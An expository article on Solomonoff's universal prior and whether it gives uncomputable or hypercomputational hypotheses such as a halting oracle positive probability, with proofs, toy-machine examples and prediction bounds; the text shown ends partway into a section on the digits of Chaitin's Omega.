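# The Solomonoff universal prior and hypercomputation: whether uncomputable hypotheses get positive probability, and whether uncomputability is a flaw of the prior

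## What are the universal prior and a hypercomputational hypothesis?

Solomonoff's universal prior is a probability distribution over sequences of bits. It gives some probability to every pattern that a computer program can produce, and more to patterns with short programs. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed it in the 1960s as a general method for predicting how a series of observations will continue. Hypercomputation is the calculation of functions that no computer program can calculate. Nobody has built a device that does this or knows whether physics allows one. The standard example is a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly reports, for any program, whether it ever stops.

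A reasoner who starts from the universal prior considers only worlds that a program could simulate. Critics, including the computer engineer Wei Dai, object that such a reasoner could never come to believe in a halting oracle, whatever the evidence. Defenders answer that the reasoner would still predict as well as any computable rival, whether or not an oracle exists. Both sides rely on the same few definitions and two short proofs.

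### The prediction task

A predictor watches a growing sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each new bit, assigns a probability to each possible value. Hutter (2005) holds in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that every induction problem can take this form.

A single function μ can represent a whole predictor, where μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with the finite string x. If μ assigns 1 to the empty string and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every x, then μ is a probability measure. Given x, the next bit is 1 with probability μ(x1)/μ(x). For example, the measure for a fair coin assigns 2^(−n) to every string of n bits.

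Log loss penalizes each prediction by −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. A prediction of 1/2 has a loss of one bit either way. A prediction of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.014 bits if it comes true and 6.6 bits if it does not. The conditional probabilities of the successive symbols in a string x multiply to give μ(x), so the total loss on x is −log₂ μ(x) (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*).

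### Random programs

Solomonoff's idea was to get the probabilities from a computer. The right kind of computer for the purpose is a monotone Turing machine, which reads its input bits in order, writes its output bits in order, and never erases anything it has written. A universal one can imitate every other such machine, provided that its input starts with a prefix describing the machine to imitate. Let a fair coin supply the input. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Since a particular program p comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits, this amounts to

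M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that no shorter initial piece of p makes the machine print x. Without that restriction, the sum would count a program again for every way of adding useless bits to its end. Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) offered a version of this prior as one of four models, with few rigorous results. Leonid Levin made the framework precise around 1970.

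A toy machine with four kinds of program shows the arithmetic. It is far from universal, but the sums work in the same way.

| Input begins with | What the machine prints | Adds to M(0) | Adds to M(01) | Adds to M(010) | Adds to M(0101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010101… for ever | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0000… for ever | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 011, then nothing more | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
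| 111 | a copy of the rest of its input | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
| Total | | 15/16 | 21/32 | 33/64 | 65/128 |

After the data 01, the probability of a 0 is 33/64 divided by 21/32, or about 0.79. After 010, the probability of a 1 is 65/66. By then the data have ruled out the all-zeros program and the program that stops, and almost all the remaining weight is on the alternating pattern. Solomonoff induction follows the same procedure with a universal machine, conditioning M on the symbols seen so far to get the probability of the next one.

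Suppose the data are 011 instead. Only the stopping program and the copying program can produce this string, so M(011) = 1/8 + 1/64 = 9/64. But M(0110) and M(0111) are just 1/128 each. The missing 1/8 comes from the program that prints nothing after 011. A probability assignment with such shortfalls is called a semimeasure, and M is one for every universal machine, because every such machine has programs that stop producing output. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows that after a string of n bits, M loses at least a fixed constant times 2^(−K(n)) of its probability. Here K, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string (in this case, the number n). The bound holds because adding a description of n to any program can make it quit after n bits. M can be rescaled to remove the shortfall, and Leike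 and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that the rescaled version predicts just as well, since rescaling only raises the probabilities.

### The same prior as a mixture

The sum over programs has a second form, which makes M look like ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Every program that produces output on the universal machine consists of a prefix naming some machine Tᵢ, followed by input for that machine. Wood and colleagues therefore group the terms by machine:

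M(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x), with wᵢ = 2^(−length of the prefix for Tᵢ).

Here νᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ, given coin flips as input, prints output beginning with x. Each νᵢ is a hypothesis about the source of the data, and wᵢ is its prior weight.

The hypotheses on this list are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, apart from a technicality about the empty string. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approximate the values from below, but with no way to know how close the current approximation is. A program can approximate νᵢ(x) by running Tᵢ on all possible inputs in parallel and adding the appropriate power of 1/2 each time an input yields x. The total climbs towards νᵢ(x), but a slow input may always add more later. Conversely, every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine. The two constructions of M were long known to agree up to constant factors.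 Wood and colleagues proved the stronger result that they define the same class of priors.

M includes semimeasures, hypotheses that can stall, so that a program can list all its members. A mixture of only the computable measures, which a program can calculate to any desired precision, can be defined, but no program can list its members. Sterkenburg explains why with an analogy from functions on whole numbers. If a program could list all the functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that are computable and always give an answer, then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be such a function, yet it would differ from every function on the list. The contradiction disappears if functions may fail to answer, because fₙ(n) may then have no value to add 1 to.

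M determines the probability of every string of data, but the probability of a *hypothesis* depends partly on how one chooses to write M as a weighted mixture of hypotheses. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives an example with three hypotheses, the first of which is an equal mixture of the other two. A prior with weight 1/3 on each makes the same predictions as a prior with weight 1/2 on each of the last two and zero on the first. A claim that M gives some hypothesis "zero probability" therefore needs care.

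### Dominance and the log-loss bound

Pick any hypothesis μ in the mixture, with weight w. No term in the sum is negative, so dropping every term except μ's can only make the sum smaller:

M(x) ≥ w · μ(x), for every string x.

This argument proves dominance. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) identifies the constant as 2^(−ℓ(q)), where q is the prefix that makes the universal machine simulate the machine behind μ.

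Now take minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) − log₂ w.

The left side is M's total log loss, and the first term on the right is μ's. M's total loss therefore never exceeds μ's by more than −log₂ w bits, however long the data run. If μ has a 100-bit prefix, M loses at most 100 bits more than μ in total, which averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. In the toy machine, the copying program amounts to a fair coin with weight 1/8, so M loses at most 3 bits more than the fair coin. A string of n ones meets this bound exactly, since the fair coin loses n bits and M loses n + 3.

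The derivation doesn't depend on where x came from, so the bound holds even on sequences that no program could have produced. The defence of M against oracles depends on this fact. Sterkenburg calls this kind of guarantee optimality and distinguishes it from reliability, which is convergence to the true probabilities when the source is computable. M is also reliable. On a computable sequence such as the binary digits of π, Hutter bounds the sum of M's squared errors by about 0.35 times the length of the shortest program for the sequence, so M's probability for the correct next digit tends to 1. If the source is uncomputable, the reliability guarantee no longer applies. The optimality guarantee still does, but it only compares M with the hypotheses in the mixture, so M can also predict badly on data where they all do.

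### The halting problem

No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops on that input. To see why, suppose a program H could. Then we could write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when it runs on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it doesn't. H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist. The result also covers programs that take no input, since a programmer can write the input into the program's text.

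A halting oracle is anything that correctly determines whether any given program halts, but is not itself a program. Its answers for a fixed list of all programs form the halting sequence, an infinite bit sequence whose i-th bit is 1 exactly when the i-th program halts. A program that printed this sequence would solve the halting problem, so no program can print it.

Two other objects carry the same information. The busy beaver function BB(k) is the largest number of steps that a halting Turing machine with k states takes from a blank tape. If a program could compute an upper bound on BB(k) for every k, one could decide whether a k-state machine halts by running it for that many steps and checking whether it had stopped. So no computable function bounds BB from above, and a refinement of the argument shows that BB eventually exceeds every computable function.

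Chaitin's Omega is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. On a machine where no halting program is the beginning of another, it equals the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all halting programs p, where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Anyone who knew the first n bits of Omega could work out which programs of up to n bits halt. They would run every program in parallel, add 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a program p halts, and wait until the total reaches the number given by those n bits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running then will never halt, because adding its term would push the total above Omega. The bits of Omega are incompressible as well as uncomputable, since a program that prints the first n of them must itself be at least n bits long, up to a fixed constant.

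Almost all sequences are uncomputable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the counting argument: one can number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than whole numbers.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Computability theory distinguishes levels of uncomputability, and these levels matter for M. A program can compute π to any requested precision and then stop, so π is computable. Omega is only lower semicomputable, because the running total just described approaches it from below, but we can never tell how large the remaining gap is.

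Limit-computability is weaker still. It requires only that a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, with no signal that they have settled. M's prediction for the next bit, M(x1)/M(x), is limit-computable. A program can approximate M(x1) and M(x) from below, but the quotient of the approximations may rise or fall as they improve, so the current estimate is not a bound on the true value. The halting sequence is also limit-computable, because a program can guess 0 for every program and change a guess to 1 if that program halts, so each guess changes at most once.

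Hutter concludes that every lower semicomputable *measure* is computable, so the mixture contains no uncomputable measures. If μ is a full measure, with no leak, then μ(x) equals 1 minus the total probability of all the other strings of the same length, and approximating their probabilities from below gives an approximation of μ(x) from above. The mixture does contain uncomputable semimeasures, including M itself, but they all leak probability.

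### What makes a hypothesis hypercomputational

A hypothesis is hypercomputational if, according to it, the observations depend on a function that no Turing machine computes. One example is "This box prints the halting sequence." Another is "This box gives the right answer about halting nine times in ten, at random", since the probabilities it assigns still depend on which programs halt. In *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, Potgieter (2004) considers a Turing machine with an accelerating clock, which might be the mechanism inside such a box. If the first step takes one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two seconds, so it can simulate every step of any program, even one that never halts.

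Randomness does not require a hypercomputational hypothesis. A fair coin produces, with probability 1, an infinite sequence that no program prints, but the hypothesis that the coin is fair is computable and belongs to the mixture. M therefore predicts coin flips as well as any method can.

Whether any hypercomputational hypothesis is true is a question about physics. The Church-Turing thesis does not settle it, though it is often cited as if it did, because the original thesis of 1936 was about what people can compute by an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing used "effective method" to mean a finite list of exact instructions that a human could carry out with paper and pencil, in finitely many steps and without insight or ingenuity. The original thesis, as Copeland and Shagrir (2019) formulate it in *The Church-Turing Thesis*,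 is that every function an idealised human computer can compute is Turing-computable. They judge the historical arguments for it more than sufficient, though short of a mathematical proof.

The physical thesis, in the version that David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed in 1985, is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish modest, bold and super-bold forms of the physical thesis, and say that nobody yet knows whether any of them is true. The answer depends heavily on what counts as computing. *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* defends a modest form on which a physical process computes a function only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the function's values, and it argues that the proposed counterexamples have not met this condition. On this view, nature might contain uncomputable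 quantities but no halting oracle that anyone could consult.

If the original thesis is right, any prediction rule that a person could follow by rote with paper and pencil is computable, so M's log-loss bound covers it. Extending this to every algorithm that a machine might run requires a further thesis, which Copeland and Shagrir keep separate because Turing's analysis of human calculation does not justify it. If the physical thesis is false, the data may come from a source that no hypothesis in the mixture describes. One can consistently accept the original thesis and doubt the physical one.

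### Two complaints

Two objections to M are often raised together but need different answers. The first is that M leaves out hypercomputational hypotheses. This objection concerns the prior's content and would apply even if M were computable. The second is that M can't be computed. It is lower semicomputable at best, its predictions are only limit-computable, and by an argument of Hilary Putnam's, no computable predictor could match its guarantees. This objection would apply even if every physical process were computable.

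The fair coin shows how different the two complaints are. As a prior it is computable, so the second complaint doesn't apply to it, but the first does, because it gives every individual sequence, including the halting sequence, probability zero. Remedies for the two complaints also conflict, because a computable measure can give positive probability to an individual sequence only if the sequence is computable. Any prior that gave the halting sequence positive probability would therefore have to be uncomputable.

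## Does the universal prior give uncomputable hypotheses positive probability?

Whether the universal prior M gives an uncomputable hypothesis positive probability depends on what counts as a hypothesis. A single uncomputable infinite sequence, such as the halting sequence, has probability zero. A set of uncomputable sequences can have positive probability, and the set of all of them does. Some of the components νᵢ that make up M are also uncomputable and have positive weight, although none of them gives the halting sequence positive probability. M assigns no probability, not even zero, to a statement about the world such as "this box is a halting oracle", because it assigns probabilities only to observations.

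### A single sequence

M's values on longer and longer beginnings of an infinite sequence X never rise, since any program that prints the first n + 1 bits also prints the first n. They therefore approach a limit r, and M gives X positive probability if r is above zero. In the toy machine described earlier, the values along 010101… are 15/16, 21/32, 33/64, 65/128 and so on. They approach 1/2, the weight of the program that prints this pattern.

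The limit is positive exactly when X is computable. It is easy to show that computable sequences have a positive limit. If a program p prints X, then every beginning of X has a value of at least 2^(−ℓ(p)), so the limit is also at least 2^(−ℓ(p)).

For the other half, suppose that r is positive. We need to show that some program prints X. Pick a fraction q between r/2 and r. Since 2q is larger than r and M's values along X fall towards r, they must drop below 2q at some length N and stay there. Now let x be any beginning of X with at least N bits. The two possible continuations satisfy

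M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x) < 2q.

The correct continuation has a value of at least r, which is more than q. That leaves less than q for the wrong one. A program can therefore find the next bit of X by approximating M(x0) and M(x1) from below, in parallel, until one of the approximations exceeds q. Only the approximation for the correct continuation will eventually exceed q, because an approximation from below never exceeds the true value. A program that contains q and the first N bits of X can repeat this step forever and print the rest of X.

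In the toy machine, r is 1/2 for the alternating sequence, so q = 0.4 works. After 01 the value is about 0.66, which is below 2q = 0.8. The continuation 010 has a value of about 0.52 and 011 has about 0.14, so only the correct one exceeds 0.4. For any given X, some pair of q and N works, so some program prints X even if we don't know which pair it uses.

The theorem is older than Solomonoff's prior. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, credit it to Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro, who published in 1956, and to Gerald Sacks, who proved it independently. In their setting, if a program that uses random bits prints a particular infinite sequence with positive probability, then some program without random bits prints that sequence too. This amounts to the same result, because M describes the output of a universal machine that runs on coin flips. Bienvenu,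 Hölzl and colleagues (2013), in *Randomness and Semi-measures*, state it for every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The proof above also covers that case, since it uses only the fact that M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure.

So the halting sequence, Omega and the busy beaver sequence each have probability zero under M. We can write the busy beaver sequence in bits as BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on. Every finite beginning of these sequences still has a positive value, because some program contains that beginning and prints it. The values shrink towards zero as the beginning gets longer, and how fast they shrink determines how well M predicts the sequence.

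A limit of zero doesn't by itself mean that M predicts badly. Almost every sequence of fair coin tosses also has a limit of zero, and M predicts those sequences as well as any method can.

### The set of all uncomputable sequences

M loses probability when programs stop printing, so we have to decide what probability it gives a set of infinite sequences. The usual choice is to count only output that never ends. Let M∞(x) be the probability that the universal machine prints an infinite sequence beginning with x. It equals the limit, as n grows, of the sum of M over all strings of length n that begin with x. Bienvenu and Porter compare this to water flowing down through a branching network. M(x) is the flow that reaches the node x, and M∞(x) is the part of it that never leaks out further down. In the toy machine, M(011) is 9/64, but 1/8 of that comes from the program that stops after printing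 011, so M∞(011) is only 1/64.

M∞ loses no probability below the root, so it extends to sets of sequences like an ordinary measure, except that its total is less than 1. Replacing M with M∞ does not change which single sequences get positive probability. Hölzl and Porter (2019) prove in *Degrees of Randomized Computability* that M∞ gives a sequence positive probability exactly when M's values along it have a positive limit.

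One program copies its random input, a sequence of fair coin tosses, to its output. The output is uncomputable with probability 1. The computable sequences can be listed, since there are no more of them than there are programs. For any ε > 0, we can cover the first sequence on the list with a set of probability ε/2, the second with one of probability ε/4, and so on. The whole list then has probability at most ε for a fair coin, and since this holds for every ε, its probability is zero. M therefore gives the set of uncomputable sequences at least the weight it gives the copying program, which is positive. Bienvenu and Porter call the example trivial, but it refutes the common claim that under M the data are certain to be computable.

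Evidence can make it more likely than not that a sequence is uncomputable. In the toy machine, the uncomputable sequences start with a probability of 1/8. After the data 001, the copying program is the only one that fits, so the probability that the full sequence is uncomputable is 1. A universal machine always has other programs that fit the data, so the probability never reaches 1. But if the data are coin tosses, this probability approaches 1 with probability 1.

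Not all the uncomputable sequences M allows for are recoded coin tosses. This follows from a theorem of Vladimir V'yugin's, which Hölzl and Porter explain in detail. For any δ above zero, there is a program that uses coin flips and prints, with probability at least 1 − δ, an uncomputable sequence from which no program can extract a random one. A sequence is random in this sense if it passes every effective statistical test in a standard family due to Per Martin-Löf. M gives the set of these non-extractable sequences positive probability too.

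### Sets that no random program can hit

Leonid Levin and V'yugin called a set of infinite sequences "negligible" if it has probability zero under M∞. This happens exactly when no program that uses coin flips has a positive chance of printing a member of the set. The universal machine simulates every such program with positive probability, so if one of them had a positive chance of printing a member, M∞ would give the set positive probability. Conversely, the universal machine is itself one of these programs, so if none of them has a positive chance, M∞ gives the set probability zero.

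A negligible set can have as many members as there are infinite sequences. One example is the set of sequences that encode the halting sequence, meaning that some program can compute the halting sequence from each of them. The set is this large because it includes every sequence with the halting answers in the even positions and arbitrary bits in the odd ones. *Diagonally non-computable functions and fireworks* (2014) lists a more general version, in which any uncomputable sequence can take the place of the halting sequence, among its negligible classes.

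To prove this, suppose a program with coin flips had a positive chance of printing a sequence that encodes the halting sequence. There are only countably many decoding programs, so at least one would have a positive chance of recovering the halting sequence from the output. Combining the two programs would give one that prints the halting sequence with positive probability, which is impossible by the theorem of de Leeuw and his colleagues.

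This version fits a realistic box better than the single-sequence version. A reasoner who tests a supposed oracle sees other data besides its answers, some of it random. But if the box works through the whole list of programs and its answers appear at known places in the data, then the complete data encode the halting sequence whatever else they contain. The data streams in which the box is always right therefore form a negligible set.

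The same is true of an unreliable box. Suppose the box gives the right answer nine times in ten, with independent random errors. Adding useless instructions to a program produces infinitely many variants that halt if and only if the original does. So for each program we can take a majority vote over the box's answers for many variants, using more variants for programs further down the list. With probability 1, only finitely many of these votes are wrong, and a decoding program can contain the corrections, so the box's output encodes the halting sequence. M gives probability zero to the set of all outputs that encode it.

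Asking for something weaker than correct halting answers does not help either. Peano arithmetic is the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. A consistent completion of it labels every sentence of arithmetic true or false without contradicting the axioms or itself. The labels need not be correct, and there are infinitely many completions. Even so, Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved that the set of completions is negligible, which means that M's total value for all the n-bit strings that begin some completion goes to zero as n grows. Bienvenu and Porter show that the set is also "deep", a stronger property which means that a program can calculate an upper bound on this total that also goes to zero.

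Yet a program that uses coin flips has a positive chance of doing some things no ordinary program can do. Number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider a function f such that f(e) always differs from program e's output on input e. No program computes such a function, because if program e computed f, its output on input e would be f(e). But we can pick each f(e) at random from 2^(e+1) possible values. The chance that f(e) matches program e's output is then at most 1/4 for program 1, 1/8 for program 2 and so on, which adds up to at most 1/2. So M gives the set of such functions positive probability. If f may take only the values 0 and 1, the set becomes negligible, because a program could turn any such f into a completion of Peano arithmetic.

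### Functions that grow too fast

M gives the busy beaver sequence (BB) probability zero. It also gives probability zero to the vaguer hypothesis that a box prints *some* function that, like BB, eventually stays above each computable function.

Suppose that a program that flips coins prints the values f(1), f(2), f(3), … of a function, and that f outgrows every computable function with probability at least p, where p > 0. For simplicity, suppose also that the program never stalls. We can then define a function g. To find g(n), run the program on all possible coin flips in parallel until runs with a total probability of at least 1 − p/2 have printed f(n), and let g(n) be the largest value of f(n) in those runs.

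This g is computable, and for each n the chance that f(n) is larger than g(n) is at most p/2. So for each n there is a chance of at least p/2 that f outgrows every computable function and yet f(n) is no larger than g(n). When infinitely many events each have a chance of at least p/2, there is a chance of at least p/2 that infinitely many of them happen. So with positive probability, f outgrows every computable function and yet f(n) is no larger than g(n) for infinitely many n. This is a contradiction, because g is computable, so an f that outgrows every computable function must exceed g from some point onwards.

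If the program sometimes stalls, we wait until the runs that have printed all the values up to f(n) have a total probability just below the chance that the program never stalls. The rest of the argument is nearly the same.

A weaker condition is that a function exceeds every computable function infinitely often, but may drop below it in between. Such functions are also uncomputable, but they are not negligible. Hölzl and Porter trace this result to unpublished work by Donald Martin. For any δ above zero, Martin's proof yields a program that prints such a function with probability at least 1 − δ.

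It isn't obvious how coin flips help here. The function our program prints must exceed every computable function g at least once. It will then exceed each g infinitely often, because raising finitely many values of g leaves it computable. But our program has to work from a list of all programs, and some of those don't halt on every input. If it waits for one of them to output a value so that it can print a larger one, it may wait forever.

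One solution is to choose at random when to take that risk. For each g on the list, our program sets aside infinitely many positions and picks a number k at random. At the first position, it prints 0 and continues while calculating g there in the background. If it gets an answer, it does the same at a later position. After k answers, it changes its behaviour once, waiting for g(n) at the next position n and then printing g(n) + 1. It gets stuck only if n is the first position it tried where g gives no answer. If it picks k from 1,000 equally likely values, the chance of that is at most 1 in 1,000. Using wider ranges for later programs on the list makes the total chance of getting stuck as small as we like.

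The claim that a box's numbers "grow too fast for any program" is ambiguous. The universal prior M gives it probability zero if it means that the numbers eventually stay above every computable function, and positive probability if it means only that no computable function bounds them.

### A component of the mixture

M is also a weighted sum of semimeasures, which many people would call its hypotheses. Some of these semimeasures are not computable. One example is the output distribution of a machine that goes through the list of all programs and flips a coin for each one. If the coin lands tails, the machine prints 0. If it lands heads, the machine runs the program and prints 1 when the program halts. If the program never halts, the machine prints nothing more.

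Let ν be the semimeasure for this machine. Under ν, after i − 1 zeros, the next bit is 1 with probability 1/2 if program i halts and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who could compute ν could therefore solve the halting problem. Yet ν is lower semicomputable, so the mixture includes it with positive weight.

This component depends on the halting problem, but it isn't the hypothesis that a halting oracle produces the data. It avoids printing a wrong 1 only because it sometimes stops producing output. It gives the first n bits of the halting sequence probability 2^(−n), as a fair coin does. The proof for single sequences works for every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so no component gives the whole halting sequence positive probability.

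The example depends on the leak, because a lower semicomputable measure that sums to 1 is computable. The hypothesis that the data will certainly be the halting sequence is a measure that sums to 1. It assigns 1 to every beginning of the halting sequence and 0 to every other string. If a program could approximate these values from below, it could compute the halting sequence by waiting to see which continuation gets a positive value. No program can do this, so the measure is not in the mixture. Bienvenu and Porter use a similar argument for measures that a program can approximate from above. Their version shows that the total needn't be 1, as long as it is a computable number.

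A component's total probability can be uncomputable without necessarily making its predictions strange. For example, a machine could run a randomly chosen program and, if that program halts, copy coin flips from then on. The probability that its output begins with a given string of n bits is Omega times 2^(−n), which is uncomputable for every n. Once the first bit has appeared, the component predicts every further bit exactly as a fair coin would.

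M can be split up in more than one way, so what it "contains" depends on the split. In the sum over programs, chance enters only through the input, whereas the equivalent mixture averages over sources that may themselves be random or uncomputable. Sunehag and Hutter conclude that acting on a belief in computable environments, in Solomonoff's sense, is the same as acting on beliefs about a much larger class that includes random ones. This equivalence holds only because a program's input can go on forever. If we mixed only finished programs that each print one fixed sequence, the set of uncomputable sequences would get probability zero.

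The same thing can happen inside one computable component. Under Laplace's rule, after k ones in n bits, the next bit is 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is easy to compute. Assuming that the data come from a biased coin, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely, gives the same predictions, even though almost all of those biases are uncomputable numbers. So whether M includes coins with uncomputable biases depends partly on how M is described.

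No way of splitting M into components gives a positive weight to either the halting sequence or the box that is right nine times in ten. Suppose M equals w times some measure μ plus a nonnegative remainder, with w > 0. Then M(x) is at least w · μ(x) for every string x. If μ were the measure for the halting sequence, M's values along that sequence would never fall below w, but they go to zero. If μ were the measure for the box, M would give a negligible set a probability of at least w, which is also impossible. Neither argument assumes that the components are lower semicomputable, so both apply however M is split.

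Some uncomputable measures pass this test. One is M∞, rescaled so that its total is 1. It isn't a component of the standard mixture, but M equals M∞ plus the part that leaks.

### A statement about the box

M is a function on strings, so it assigns no probability to the statement "This box is a halting oracle", which is neither a string of bits nor a set of sequences. To get a probability, we first have to restate it as a claim about observations, and there are several ways to do that.

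The hypothesis could mean that the box will answer correctly for the first thousand programs on the list. M gives this a positive probability, as it does for any finite number of programs. The hypothesis could also mean that the box will answer correctly for every program on the list. M gives this probability zero, because the set of data streams in which every answer is correct is negligible.

A third option is to count only the questions people will ever ask the box, in which case the result depends on what they ask. Suppose the experimenters follow a fixed rule and ask only about programs whose behaviour they can eventually settle by proof. A program could search for the same proofs, so the correct answers form a computable sequence, and M gives that sequence positive probability even if the questions never end.

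None of these translations is equivalent to the original statement. A box might contain an enormous table with the right answer to every question anyone will ask, and be useless for all other questions. Such a table and a true oracle would produce the same observations. Since M is defined only on observations, it can't give the two hypotheses different probabilities, though a prior over sentences could.

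Programs in the mixture can still represent the idea of an oracle. One of them might simulate a mathematician who is convinced that the box is an oracle and announces odds for each answer. If the odds are good, conditioning on the data increases the program's share of M. That share measures how well the program predicts, not the probability that the mathematician is right about the box.

A familiar argument against M is that it gives the oracle a prior probability of zero, which no finite amount of evidence can raise because conditioning on finite data leaves zero at zero. This is correct if "the oracle" means the set of data streams in which the box is right about every program. But M always gives the box's next answer a positive probability of being right, and that probability can be close to 1 even though the probability that every answer will be right remains zero.

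## How well does the prior predict the output of a halting oracle?

The universal prior M predicts a halting oracle's answers very well if the questions follow a fixed list, but it may do no better than random guessing if each question depends on the earlier answers. In both cases, M gives the whole infinite sequence of answers probability zero.

M's total log loss on any uncomputable sequence grows without limit, but it may grow very slowly. If some program of L bits prints output that begins with x, then M(x) is at least 2^(−L) and the loss on x is at most L bits. So a short description of the data guarantees good predictions, even if nobody could have found that description in advance.

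### The halting sequence

If k of the first n bits of the halting sequence are 1s, a program that contains n and k can compute all n bits. It runs the first n programs on the list in parallel until k of them have halted. The others will never halt, so it prints a 1 for each program that has halted and a 0 for each of the rest.

Jānis Barzdins published a bound of this kind in 1968. It covers every set whose members a program can list, including the set of halting programs. In *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008) state that some program of at most log₂ n + c bits, given n, outputs the first n yes-or-no answers about membership, where c doesn't depend on n.

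A program given no input must contain both n and k, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits, plus a few to mark where the first number ends. For n = 1,000,000, each number takes 20 bits and the marker about 9. Kummer proved in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* that for some sets, 2 log₂ n is the best possible at infinitely many lengths n if the program must print exactly n bits and stop.

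M doesn't require the program to stop there, and this saves about half of the bits. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, proves Barzdins's bound by rounding n up to a power of 2. One million rounds up to 2^20, or 1,048,576. The program then needs only the exponent 20, which takes about 9 bits with its marker, and the number of halting programs among the first 2^20, which takes 20 bits. It prints slightly more than a million answers, and M counts it all the same. In general,

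−log₂ M(first n halting bits) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c.

Barzdins's theorem concerns program lengths, and this inequality for M follows from Gács's proof by a short calculation. The constant c covers the instructions for running and counting programs, so it depends on the universal machine that defines M. Over the first million answers, M's total loss is at most 29 bits plus c, compared with a million bits for a fair coin.

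The same figure limits the number of wrong guesses if we always guess the bit that M makes more likely. Whenever a guess is wrong, M gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the total loss. So at most 29 + c of the first million guesses are wrong.

An example with eight programs shows how M can predict answers that no program can work out. Program 3 halts after 2 steps, program 1 after 5, program 7 after 40 and program 4 after 900, and the other four never halt. The correct answers are therefore 10110010, with 1 for halting. A mixture gives equal weight to nine hypotheses, one for each possible number of halting programs. Each hypothesis waits until that number of programs have halted and then prints its answers.

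| Number of halting programs assumed | What the hypothesis prints | First wrong bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000000 | 1st |
| 1 | 00100000 | 1st |
| 2 | 10100000 | 4th |
| 3 | 10100010 | 4th |
| 4 | 10110010 | none |
| 5 to 8 | nothing, because the wait never ends | |

The first answer eliminates the hypotheses that assume 0 or 1, and the fourth eliminates those that assume 2 or 3. The total loss is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, compared with 8 bits for predicting with a fair coin. After the first answer, the mixture is never wrong about a program that runs forever, because every hypothesis that prints anything lists only programs that halt. Its predictions are uncertain only for programs that run longer than every halting program before them on the list. This includes program 4 but not program 7, because any hypothesis that runs the programs for the 900 steps program 4 needs has already run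 program 7 until it halted.

The unreliable box described earlier is right nine times in ten. Even someone who knew all the correct answers and the error rate would lose about 0.47 bits per answer, or about 469,000 bits over a million answers. M loses at most about 29 + c bits more than this person, because the mixture includes a program that rebuilds the correct answers by counting and then flips one in ten at random. Here c is slightly larger because the program must also describe the error rate.

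These are the predictions of the ideal M, and no program can compute them. The mixture includes the hypothesis with the correct count, but nobody can pick it out. Someone who approximates M by running programs can't tell a hypothesis that will never print anything from one that will print something after another trillion years.

The second half of Barzdins's theorem, as Daylight and colleagues state it, concerns a set whose members a program can list. For any computable time limit, a program that finishes within the limit needs at least cn bits to describe the set's first n membership answers, where c is above zero and depends on the limit. The result also applies to prediction, because standard data compression methods can turn any computable predictor into a program with a computable time limit that describes the data in about as many bits as the predictor's total loss. On this set, then,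 the loss of every computable predictor grows in proportion to n, while M's grows like log₂ n.

The halting sequence has the same property if the list of programs is compact enough. For each number i, some program searches Barzdins's set for i and halts only if i is there. If that program's position on the list is never more than a fixed multiple of i, a computable predictor that did well on the halting sequence would give a short description of Barzdins's set that could be decoded quickly, and no such description exists.

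### The digits of Omega

Chaitin's Omega, the halting probability, packs the information in the halting sequence so tightly that M can hardly predict its binary digits at all.

Gács gives a short proof of Chaitin's result that these digits are incompressible. Suppose a program p prints the first n digits. As explained earlier, those digits determine which programs of up to n bits halt, so we can collect the outputs of the halting programs and find the first string that isn't among them. No program of up to n bits prints this string, but p combined with a fixed set of extra instructions does. So p can be shorter than n bits by at most a constant.

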